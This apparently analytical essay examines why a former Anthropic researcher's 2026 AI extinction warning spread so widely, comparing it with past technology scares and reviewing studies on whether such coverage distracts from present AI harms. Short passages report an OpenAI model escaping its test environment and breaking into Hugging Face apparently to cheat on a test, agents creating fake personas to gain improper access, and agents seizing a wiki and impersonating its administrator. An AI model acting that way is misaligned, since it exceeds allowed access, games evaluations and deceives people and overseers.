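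Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. Lichtenberg, Forlini and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* all reported the 10% figure but left out the reassurance about present models. The Daily Wire, which considered the affair a stunt, quoted that reassurance.

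Politicians joined in over the next two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The response was bipartisan, as Lichtenberg writes, but only three of the 22 American governors and members of Congress who responded with calls for regulation were Republicans, according to a tally cited by The Daily Wire.

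Television networks quickly booked Coxon, who talked to Bret Baier on Fox, Anderson Cooper on CNN and Ari Melber on MS NOW. He also gave interviews to Wired, Time and Axios, and had a Wikipedia article within a day, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Joe Rogan's show, the biggest podcast, released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, on the day Coxon resigned.

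Rebuttals and further support both began to appear within two days. By September 13 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". As paddo pointed out, he also published a plan to keep building AI.

### A summer of break-ins

Coxon's explanation is that it was "basically a question of timing". In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its guardrails turned off when the model got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. Willison (2026) describes the incident in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own that month. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) adds that AI agents in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute had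 created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies.

The latest disclosure came only days before Coxon's post. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and one had impersonated its administrator, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026).

None of these incidents killed anybody, but they had high signal value. Until July, listeners had to imagine an AI system escaping from its developers. After that, Coxon could cite a real case, and he told Baier there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control them".

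A second explanation is that people were already angry about data centres. Lichtenberg reports that three separate trackers found American opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Someone with a large electricity bill has a reason to share a post in which an insider calls AI companies irresponsible, even if they have no special reason to fear extinction.

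Both explanations fit the earlier warnings, which did not spread. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, ChatGPT was five months old and most people were still amazed by it. Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning, months before the break-ins.

But a receptive public can't have been enough to make a warning spread. In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, all far more senior than Coxon, but the letter drew a much weaker political response than Coxon's warning. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, published a blog post about his concerns for humanity earlier in the week Coxon resigned, yet Forlini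 treats Coxon's warning as perhaps the first to become truly mainstream.

The letter was a policy request from a crowd, whereas Coxon's post told a personal story with a villain and used the words "kill us all". Nobody can tell from one comparison which difference mattered, but the plain wording is a good candidate. Coxon's story also fits the podcast producers' preference for a guest who has given something up, though some coverage exaggerated what he gave up. Forlini praises him for giving up his Anthropic shares, while Gizmodo explains that he hadn't been there long enough for them to vest.

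### A warning about jobs

Shumer's essay about AI replacing workers appeared on X in the same month as Sharma's post and drew about 33 times as many views, which is some reason to doubt that extinction is the most gripping subject. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reports that Shumer called AI "a general substitute for cognitive work" and argued that it will therefore replace lawyers, programmers, journalists and most other people who work at a screen. Workers displaced by earlier automation could retrain for other jobs, but he argued that AI would be improving at those jobs too. He advised readers to get their finances in order.

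In February, Shumer's warning about jobs spread much further than Sharma's warning that the world was in peril. Seven months later, an extinction warning got five times as many views as Shumer's had. Since human nature presumably stayed the same, this suggests that the public had changed. The February comparison involves only one pair of posts, though, and Shumer's offered practical advice to anyone with an office job, while Sharma's was a farewell to colleagues.

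Critics who called Shumer's essay an advertisement had a better case than those who said the same of Coxon, because Shumer sells AI tools and his essay encouraged people to use them. Staff at the Daily Wire disagreed about the essay, though they work for the same business and have the same readers. Tim Rice, the site's Washington bureau chief, mocked it as a sales pitch, while Matt Walsh, one of its hosts, called it "a really good article".

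### How much did Hubinger's endorsement matter?

Axios reported that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. A company can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled or junior, but it can less easily dismiss the person in charge of the relevant research. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg counts this internal support as one of the real differences from earlier episodes.

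Favreau reacted 17 minutes before Hubinger did, so the warning had already spread beyond AI researchers before Hubinger endorsed it. Measuring the endorsement's effect would require view counts for every few minutes of that evening, which X has not published. But the endorsement gave journalists a new story, with a number in it, on a day when many had missed the Journal's exclusive.

### Was it a campaign?

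The Daily Wire calls the episode "an op" by Anthropic, meant to advertise its products and win regulations that would hurt its competitors. The Daily Wire's best evidence is researcher Parker Thayer's finding that officers of three groups campaigning on AI safety reposted Coxon within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received money on the recommendation of a fund that advises Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor.

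Lambert offers a milder version, "opportunistic media coordination". He suspects Coxon told safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, which he regards as normal practice, but he gives no evidence. Coxon told Baier he had not coordinated with any third party. The Journal exclusive was certainly planned, but so are many announcements. Hinton, for example, gave The New York Times an interview when he left Google.

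Safety groups already had a network in place. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a declaration on AI policy alongside the Future of Life Institute's usual allies. Such a network can quickly get a post to journalists and politicians.

It is much harder to see how a network could produce 100 million views. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, argues that if a fake grassroots campaign could do that in a day, the AI industry "would have a much better image". The industry's campaigns may have had duller material, but paid promotion has not brought safety groups that many views either. ControlAI's paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, less than a sixtieth of what Coxon got without paying.

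Coordination therefore helps to explain how the warning began to spread, but little else. Even for that early spread, the comparison with earlier warnings is incomplete, because nobody seems to have checked whether Leike's and Sharma's friends also reposted their warnings within minutes.

### How much was luck?

A hundredfold difference in views seems to demand a very large cause. A simple model shows why it doesn't. Suppose a post starts with some views from the author's own contacts, and each view leads, through reposts and recommendations, to r further views on average. As long as r is below 1, the spread eventually dies out, and the total is:

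total views = first views ÷ (1 − r)

These values of r would have produced the three resignation posts' totals if each post had started with 100,000 views (an invented figure).

| Post | Total views | Further views per view (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 1 million | 0.900 |
| Leike | 6.1 million | 0.984 |
| Coxon | 100 million | 0.999 |

Coxon's post needed to be only 11% better than Sharma's at generating further views, and less than 2% better than Leike's. A recent break-in, a plainer sentence, or a famous person happening to be on X at nine in the evening could easily account for differences that small. The model simplifies real sharing, where r changes as a post ages and as the platform's ranking system reacts to it. But it does suggest that explaining why Coxon's post spread doesn't require a cause a hundred times stronger.

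Lambert also attributes the warning's spread to changed conditions. He compares earlier warnings about AI risk to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried by September. He says nobody, including Coxon, expected this warning to spread.

### When repetition makes a claim plausible

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that grows by repetition is an availability cascade. Lichtenberg applies it to Coxon's warning. The process goes roughly like this:

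1. Somebody states publicly that a danger is serious.
2. Coverage makes the danger easy to call to mind, and people tend to think a danger is more likely when it comes to mind easily.
3. Some of them repeat the claim, either because they now believe it or because silence would look complacent.
4. Other people hear it from more and more sources, find it more plausible for that reason, and repeat it in turn.

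Nobody in this chain needs new evidence about AI, and the process works as well for false claims as for true ones. We therefore can't tell from the 169 million views whether Coxon is more or less credible than Sharma or Hinton.

In a related process, called an information cascade, sensible people can end up copying each other. Suppose several editors must each decide whether the extinction warning is serious, and each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. The first two editors both think it is serious and run the story. The third has the opposite hunch, but he sees that two editors have run the story, so he reasonably sets his hunch aside and runs it too. Every later editor is in the same position. A thousand newspapers may eventually carry the story, but their agreement reflects only the first two editors' hunches. When those two hunches agree, there is a 31% chance that both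 are wrong (0.16 ÷ 0.52).

Counting the independent judgments behind a warning is a better way to weigh it than counting the people who repeat it. Hubinger's post added a judgment that was at least partly independent, because he works on the problem, though he and Coxon had worked at the same company and probably knew many of the same arguments. Favreau's "Concerning!" did not add an independent judgment. If ten outlets report Hubinger's 10%, they have still passed on only one estimate.

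A Fox News column, republished by WFMD as *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026), admitted that journalists covering AI "have little idea how serious that threat is" and that the volume of coverage had itself fed the sense of crisis.

### Playing the warning down

Others played the warning down. When asked whether he had concerns about AI, President Trump answered, "I don't have any". On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Bode called the extinction stories fiction, and Serazio called them a sales pitch. The engineer Bryan Cantrill titled his response "The contagion of fear" (Willison, 2026).

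Several critics objected more to the warning's lack of detail than to its conclusion. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof of specific negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, since he had revealed nothing that wasn't public. Forlini largely agrees, and complains that Coxon proposed no law and named no project to shut down. The missing details did make Coxon less useful to regulators, but they weaken the warning itself less, because it was about what future systems might do, which no leaked email could prove.

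The Daily Wire's better objection is that Coxon never explained how AI would get from hacking a website to killing everybody. It argues that the systems running nuclear plants, for example, are physically cut off from the internet. In interviews Coxon mentioned bioweapons, persuasion and a million drones, but didn't explain how an AI system would get hold of such weapons and use them.

Even hostile coverage spread the warning. The Daily Wire quoted Coxon and his colleagues at length and said their concerns should be taken seriously whatever their motives. Moody dismissed the word "rogue" as good for "clickbait headlines", but the article's headline reported that worried researchers wanted AI development to slow down.

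No one seems to have measured how fast the coverage declined, but the published view counts give a rough idea of how quickly people stopped looking at the post.

| Source of the count | Hours after the post | Views | Average views per hour since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani | 21 | Over 100 million | 4.7 million |
| Forlini | 44 | Over 150 million | 2.2 million |
| paddo | 114 | 169 million | 270,000 |

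The hourly rate of new viewers fell by about 94% in under five days, and it was never close to the "tens of millions" that The Daily Wire described. News coverage lasted longer than interest in the post. On the Media ran its long segment on the subject ten days after the resignation. On October 6, four weeks after the resignation, IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) was still reporting Coxon's warnings, alongside a comedian's jokes about the president's voluntary safety accord.

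## Did earlier technologies get the same treatment?

Nuclear power got the same treatment, but only after an accident in 1979. The American press had paid much less attention to earlier accidents, some of which killed people. Genetically modified food and nanotechnology never became major stories in the leading American newspapers, even when campaigners or technologists tried to raise the alarm. The outlets involved earned money in much the same way, so business models can't be the main reason for the differences.

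### What kills people and what makes the news

In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared newspaper coverage of different causes of death with the number of deaths from each. According to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, they found about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases combined, although diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people. The 1,000 figure must be a mistake, because the United States then had roughly 20,000 homicides and 1.9 million deaths of every kind a year, so the ratio was below 100. If it was 90, each homicide still got about 270 times as many articles as each death from disease.

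The imbalance has persisted as news has moved online. Our World in Data compared the causes of American deaths in 2023 with coverage by The New York Times, The Washington Post and Fox News. Rarer causes such as homicide got more coverage than everyday ones such as heart disease, according to FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs. what we usually die from* (2025). *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, by Gardiner and Allan, describes another recent study, in which homicide and terrorism overshadowed the chronic diseases that cause 70% of American deaths.

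Singer and Endreny (1994), in *Reporting on Risk*, studied news coverage of all kinds of hazards. They monitored 15 American outlets for four months in 1984, and some of them for four weeks in 1960, and found 3,828 stories. The number of stories about a hazard had essentially no relationship to the number of deaths it caused. The outlets favoured accidents that killed five or more people at once, and reported harm that had already happened much more than the chance of future harm.

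One well-known study, *Media Coverage of Hazard Events* (Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues, 1996), seems to contradict this. It examined 128 events and found that only objective facts, such as the number of casualties and the amount of damage, predicted how much coverage an event got. The full articles were less emotional than bare factual summaries of the same events, even when the hazard was nuclear or toxic, and they tended to give the impression that the authorities were acting responsibly. In *Media underplay technology hazards*, Freudenburg suggests that reporters may be "underplaying the dangers inherent to a technological world".

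Both findings can be right because they compare different things. A plane crash that kills 200 people gets more coverage than one that kills five, as Freudenburg and colleagues would expect. Heart disease gets little coverage because it kills people one at a time, without an event to report. Researchers still disagree about tone. Sandman (1994) holds in *Media Coverage of Risk Controversies* that alarming content is more common than reassuring content, except perhaps in a crisis, when journalists may want to prevent panic.

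By either test, a danger that has not yet killed anyone should get little news coverage. That fits the small share of AI articles from 2022 to 2024 that mentioned extinction.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Singer and Endreny found that most American stories about nuclear energy emphasised its benefits in 1960 and its drawbacks by 1984. The best-known account of this change is a 1989 study by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who traced how television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns had framed nuclear power since 1945. Early coverage mostly presented it as progress.

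After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, two other frames took over, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. "Public accountability" presented nuclear power as a business that puts profit ahead of safety, and "runaway technology" as something people could no longer control. A Time cover showed the reactor under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Stories about AI extinction often combine both frames.

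The accident itself does not explain the change. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* points out that the United States had several nuclear accidents between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Some caused deaths, which Three Mile Island did not do immediately, yet they got far less attention. In 1979 several things helped the story spread:

- *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had come out less than two weeks earlier.
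- There was little other news that week.
- The company that ran the plant made reassuring statements and then had to retract them.

In the first week, the accident took up 40% of evening television news. In one poll, 36% of respondents believed it would produce a mushroom cloud.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994) reports that a government task force called the coverage of radiation "abysmally inadequate". The task force compared some radiation reports to a baseball score without the team names. Readers who were told a radiation level could not tell whether they needed to leave.

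Whether the coverage was also too negative depends on the benchmark. The Center for Media and Public Affairs, a research group, studied 13 years of nuclear coverage in seven major outlets and called it unfairly negative. In its surveys, between 69% and 82% of engineers, energy scientists and nuclear specialists favoured rapid nuclear development, compared with 24% of science journalists. Measured against expert opinion, the press amplified the risk. But some of these experts worked in the nuclear industry or in research that depended on it, so they also had an interest in its growth.

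Coverage before the accident had a different weakness. *Mass Media Differences in "Nuclear News" Reporting* (Williams and Williams, 1975) examined 33 months of news from The New York Times, a news magazine and the three television networks, and concluded that the public had little chance to learn about safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material. So few reporters or audience members knew much about nuclear power when they suddenly needed to understand it.

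### Genetically modified food

American coverage of genetically modified (GM) crops stayed modest even when campaigners found a good story. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, had got into human food. He sent taco shells to a laboratory, which detected StarLink in them. He then searched a newspaper database for a receptive reporter and chose one at The Washington Post. Food companies recalled millions of boxes of products.

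Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, analysed all 767 articles on plant biotechnology that they found in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1978 to 2004. Coverage stayed below 20 articles a year for most of the 1990s and peaked in 2000, largely because of StarLink, a genetically modified corn.

| Subject | Articles in 2000 |
|---|---|
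| Gun control | Over 1,000 |
| Microsoft antitrust case | 702 |
| Nuclear energy | 403 |
| Climate change | 234 |
| Year 2000 computer problem | 196 |
| GM crops | 155 |
| Nanotechnology | 33 |
| UFOs and alien abductions | 24 |

Even in its peak year, the subject got only about one and a half articles a week in each newspaper. StarLink was competing for coverage with a disputed presidential election. Nisbet and Huge also blame the fact that regulatory agencies made most of the US government's decisions about GM crops, while Congress and the White House were rarely involved. Editors therefore left the story to science and business reporters, who wrote about rules and markets. By contrast, stem cell research became a political and moral fight in 2001, and the same two newspapers ran nearly 500 articles about it in about eight months.

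Europe reacted very differently to the same crops. Consumer, labour and environmental groups had more influence on policy there, and protests in 1999 drew attention to the possible dangers. In Britain, biotechnology became controversial during the 1990s, and public opinion followed the press with some delay. Newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic made their money from advertising and sales, so their business models seem unlikely to explain the difference.

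AI has already moved from specialist reporters to political ones, most visibly after Jacob Coxon's warning. If Nisbet and Huge are right, that shift alone should produce more coverage, with more emphasis on conflict.

### Grey goo and the year 2000

The closest precedent for AI extinction warnings may be "grey goo". In 1986 Eric Drexler, a leading advocate of nanotechnology, described how tiny machines that copy themselves could spread out of control and consume the living world. In April 2000 Bill Joy, who was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and, like Coxon, an insider, warned in Wired magazine that self-copying technologies could lead to human extinction.

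Joy's essay became famous among technologists, but the two newspapers ran only 33 articles on any aspect of nanotechnology that year, compared with 24 about UFOs. Sharon Friedman and Brenda Egolf later tracked American and British coverage of nanotechnology's health and environmental risks and found relatively little. In 2004 Drexler, the best-known source of the grey goo fear, argued that it was misplaced because manufacturers would have no need for self-copying machines. Nobody had built such a machine, and there was no accident to revive the story.

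Early warnings about the year 2000 computer problem also came from people in the industry. Many programs stored years as two digits, and programmers feared these programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. The danger had a fixed date, which gave editors a reason to run stories beforehand and a natural point to stop. The table's count of 196 articles misses most of the warnings because it begins on the day the failures were due. The count also comes from a keyword search, so it doesn't show how many of the articles were alarming.

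Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, partly because of the warnings, and few serious failures occurred. The small number of failures doesn't show that the media exaggerated the problem, since a warning that leads people to fix a problem will look wrong afterwards. Telling exaggeration from successful prevention would require comparing similar organisations that did and didn't repair their systems. The same difficulty could arise with AI if safety work succeeds.

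### How long do scares last?

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem follows a pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle:

1. The problem exists, but only specialists pay much attention to it.
2. An event alarms the public, and people are confident that somebody can solve it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest fades, and a newer problem takes its place.
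5. The problem gets occasional attention, and organisations created to solve it continue their work.

In this account, interest can fade even if the danger hasn't. American coverage of GM crops fits fairly well, with a small peak in 1987 and a larger one in 2000. Major stories can also be brief. Bryce and colleagues studied 20 years of American risk news and found that 14 major events got an average of 40 days of coverage, with a range of two to 169 days.

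But some issues keep the public's attention, and *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around?* uses gun control to examine why. Three Mile Island drew a second wave of coverage when an official report came out. Nisbet and Huge add that Downs did not explain what drives the cycle. They borrow an answer from the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who argued that newspapers and legislatures have room for only a few problems at a time. An issue may therefore disappear because another has displaced it, even if no one has lost interest in it.

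Extinction warnings have come in at least two waves, in 2023 and in September 2026, which fits Downs's view that an issue that has been through the cycle once is more likely to attract attention again. His theory is less useful for predicting when that will happen. Coverage of Coxon's warning was still appearing after four weeks, which is not unusual given an average of 40 days.

### Does more coverage turn people against a technology?

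In the early 1980s the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that opposition to a technology rises with the amount of coverage it gets, regardless of the coverage's tone. Suppose a newspaper doubles its AI coverage from 50 articles a month to 100, and half are favourable in both months. If Mazur is right, more readers will turn against AI, whereas opinion should stay about the same if it depends on tone.

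His evidence was that coverage tended to rise along with indirect signs of opposition, such as the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters. But demonstrations are news, so protest could have caused some of the coverage. An accident could also cause both coverage and protest.

Polls on nuclear power can't show whether the volume of coverage had an effect of its own. The share of Americans willing to have a nuclear plant in their community fell from 58% in 1971 to 28% in 1980, which seems to support him. But opinion had been turning throughout the 1970s, before the accident, and coverage became more negative as it increased.

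In 1994 Mazur wrote that there was "considerable documentation" that opposition to a technology rises and falls with the volume of reporting on it. But Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, found that nobody had published new data on this hypothesis since Mazur's original work, though many writers had cited it. Gutteling tested it using data on media content and public reactions from an international project on biotechnology, and the data did not support it.

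The StarLink affair is also evidence against Mazur's hypothesis, because American concern about GM crops stayed low while coverage reached a record. But that record was only 155 articles in two newspapers, and the amount of coverage may matter only above some higher level. Other research on GM food did find that perceived risk rose and fell with media attention. The hypothesis may hold for some technologies, but the evidence is too weak to assume that every extra AI story makes the public more hostile.

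### Dangers the press neglected

None of the numerous stories about the space shuttle that Singer and Endreny found in American outlets from 1984 mentioned any risk. Two years later, Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board, and reporters began to write about the danger. By 2003, the subject could dominate the news. The loss of Columbia that year was the only technology story among Bryce and colleagues' 14 major events, and even a lesser shuttle problem in 2005 drew noticeable coverage.

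The space shuttle was spectacular and popular, officials gave reporters plenty of information about it, and it had not yet had a fatal accident. Reporters therefore had many reasons to cover it but few to dwell on the risk. Much AI news is similar, since it consists of product launches and company announcements.

The news media neglected pandemics in a related way. Neither the 2009 swine flu outbreak nor the 2014 Ebola outbreak got enough sustained coverage to count as a major event in Bryce and colleagues' data. When COVID-19 arrived, the number of health risk articles rose by 2,368%. Preparation has to happen between outbreaks, when there is nothing new to report. If the danger from AI is real, a warning about it would likewise be most useful before there is a disaster to report.

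Conflict also affects coverage. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018) describes how the news media largely missed Wisconsin's 2016 repeal of its ban on new nuclear plants, an important political change for a technology that once took up 40% of the evening news. Supporters had worked to frame the repeal in a way that avoided a fight.

Financial interests sometimes lead a publication directly to neglect a danger. In the 1930s, the American trade magazine Asbestos kept quiet about the lung disease that asbestos causes, at the request of the industry it served. The magazine risked losing money if it offended that industry. Its editor acknowledged the request and the magazine's silence in a 1935 letter to the president of an asbestos company.

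### How AI differs

The table compares AI with the four earlier technologies. "Sales" includes both single copies and print subscriptions.

| | Who gave the warning | Accidents | Everyday use | How the media earned money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Mostly campaigners | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Electricity only | Advertising and sales |
| GM food | Environmental and consumer groups | Unapproved maize in food | Often unknowing | Advertising and sales |
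| Nanotechnology | An advocate and a technology executive | None | Very little in 2000 | Advertising and sales |
| Year 2000 problem | Programmers and other specialists | Few serious failures | Constant | Advertising and sales |
| AI | Often the people who build it | Break-ins that killed nobody | Common | Advertising, digital subscriptions, sponsors and donors |

With nuclear power, reporters could set worried citizens against a confident industry. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, complained that "nonexperts" were now in charge while most scientific experts still supported the technology. AI fits that story less well because company researchers and executives give some of the gravest warnings. Since these warnings come from insiders, they are harder to dismiss as ignorance, though skeptics can more easily call them advertising. Joy's example shows that an insider's warning is not enough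 to produce heavy coverage.

An accident seems to matter more. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* argued, before the events of 2026, that a visible AI accident could quickly change public opinion, especially if people already distrusted the companies. The summer's break-ins and the later response to Coxon partly fit that prediction. But the article relies on one nuclear accident and warns that luck and media attention may decide which accident matters. An AI accident with no victims could easily have been forgotten, as some other reactor accidents were.

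Daily use of a technology could make warnings about it more or less frightening. People who use a chatbot to write emails may find it hard to imagine it as a threat to humanity, but the year 2000 problem was frightening because people depended on computers. The case of GM food doesn't show which effect is stronger, since many Americans ate it without knowing.

### Did business models make the difference?

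Dependence on advertising and sales can't by itself explain why outlets' coverage of hazards varied. In the late twentieth century, outlets with that business model ignored several reactor accidents, frightened their audiences about another, and overlooked the danger of the space shuttle. Singer and Endreny also found that the hazards with the most stories in 1960 tended to have the most in 1984. Homicide still gets disproportionate coverage, on subscription sites as well as on cable television.

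Exaggeration is not new either. When Singer and Endreny checked news stories against the research they cited, two-fifths contained a statement that differed substantially from the original. NBC reported that scientists had studied 133 men who had massive heart attacks while exercising, but only nine of them had been exercising at the time. NBC sold advertising, but it did not have click-through rates to consider.

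The best evidence on change over time comes from Britain. For *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press*, Rooke (2020) collected 63,423 articles about risk from national daily newspapers and interviewed 20 journalists. He judged amplification partly by the volume of coverage and partly by how certain the articles sounded.

| Period | Amplification | Main features |
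|---|---|---|
| 1985–1994 | Low | Few articles, much uncertainty |
| 1995–2004 | High | Rapid growth, more claims of certainty |
| 2005–2014 | Low | Many articles, more scientists quoted |
| 2015–2017 | Possibly rising | More opinion articles |

The number of articles rose from 803 in 1995 to 2,654 in 2004. Journalists told Rooke that the turning point was BSE ("mad cow disease"). Newspapers had argued that it could infect people while the government insisted that beef was safe. In the mid-1990s the government admitted that the newspapers had been right. Reporters then distrusted official reassurance about other technologies and relied heavily on campaign groups that were confident of hidden harm.

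The press amplified warnings less after 2004, as reporters turned to academic scientists, who spoke more cautiously. Newspapers were losing print advertising to the internet in the same years, which suggests that financial pressure does not reliably make the press more alarmist.

Business models may still have affected the most recent period. The average number of opinion articles about risk rose 81%, from 136 a year to 246, and opinion usually costs less to produce than reporting. Journalists also said newsroom pressures encouraged them to repackage academic press releases without questioning them. But the period covers only three years, and Rooke calls his findings about it somewhat speculative. The low cost of opinion articles can also help either side of the AI debate, since mocking the extinction warning takes a columnist no more time than repeating it.

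## Does the coverage change what audiences believe?

Reading about AI catastrophe makes people somewhat more worried about it, at least immediately afterwards. It does not seem to make them less worried about the harm AI is already doing. These findings come from short experiments, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of months of coverage. No poll seems to show whether the stories of September 2026 changed public opinion.

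Even a clear change in opinion would not show that coverage affects what people or governments do. Readers can come to fear extinction without changing how they vote, and a senator can propose a law after watching news that most voters ignore.

### The distraction argument

Many critics of extinction stories say they draw attention away from present harms. Two essays made this case on September 14, 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. One of them, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), responded to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, who had just called for a slowdown. Lennard leaves open whether they meant it, but argues that talk of extinction helps them avoid the subject of the harm their technology already does. Lennard also finds the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning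 against data centres and AI in classrooms.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon was sincere. But Ball argues that fraud, child abuse images and political deepfakes need urgent legislation, and that talk of extinction can distract from them even if nobody intends it to. Ball also thinks the phrase "gone rogue" shifts the blame from companies to software. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

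Two weeks later, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) gave an example of a neglected story. CNN had reported that a US military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle thinks this could have started a nuclear war, and complains that hardly anybody cared because people were busy imagining rogue AI.

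Biddle argues that an ordinary error by today's AI could have led to extinction, so the example doesn't fit neatly into a contest between present harms and extinction. It also doesn't show that one story displaced the other, because a story can get little attention for many reasons and Biddle does not compare its coverage with that of similar military stories from quieter weeks.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. Critics often say, for example, that extinction talk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if extinction talk did bring in money, that wouldn't mean anyone had stopped working on bias or fraud.

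The argument also contains two claims, one about the public's worries and one about the priorities of governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Experiments on readers can test only the claim about the public.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

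*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the main test of this question. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

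Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who saw the existential-risk headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Statistically clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
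| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 predictions. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look true by chance even if all were false.

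The headlines raised concern about catastrophe slightly, by an average of 0.28 points, as if 28 in every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. When Study 3 measured the same concern on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and whose published figures imply that any real drop was probably smaller than about 0.2 points out of ten. In Study 1, extinction headlines even made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. This may be because one worry about AI makes another easier to believe, but the effect was also weaker in Study 3.

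In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is strange if they took extinction to mean everyone dying. Some may not have, and a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate extinction far above mass unemployment.

This study is good evidence against one simple version of the distraction claim, in which a few alarming headlines push other worries out of people's minds. It can't rule out a slower effect, because each person saw one set of headlines and answered one survey. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

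The experiment also did not test the most obvious way extinction stories could distract readers from present harms. It added extinction headlines to whatever participants already knew. In a newspaper, an extinction story may take the place of one about a biased mortgage algorithm, so that readers never hear about the algorithm. To test this, researchers could give two groups a news site to use for a month, one with eight stories about present harms and the other with four of those stories and four about extinction.

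### Longer exposures

Two studies from 2026 gave people more than headlines. In one, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 Americans answer questions before and after reading long excerpts from three published articles about AI's dangers, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons.

Participants came away with a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit a change than no change, was about 147,000. Participants also had less faith in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. That result is less secure because the survey asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may account for some of the drop.

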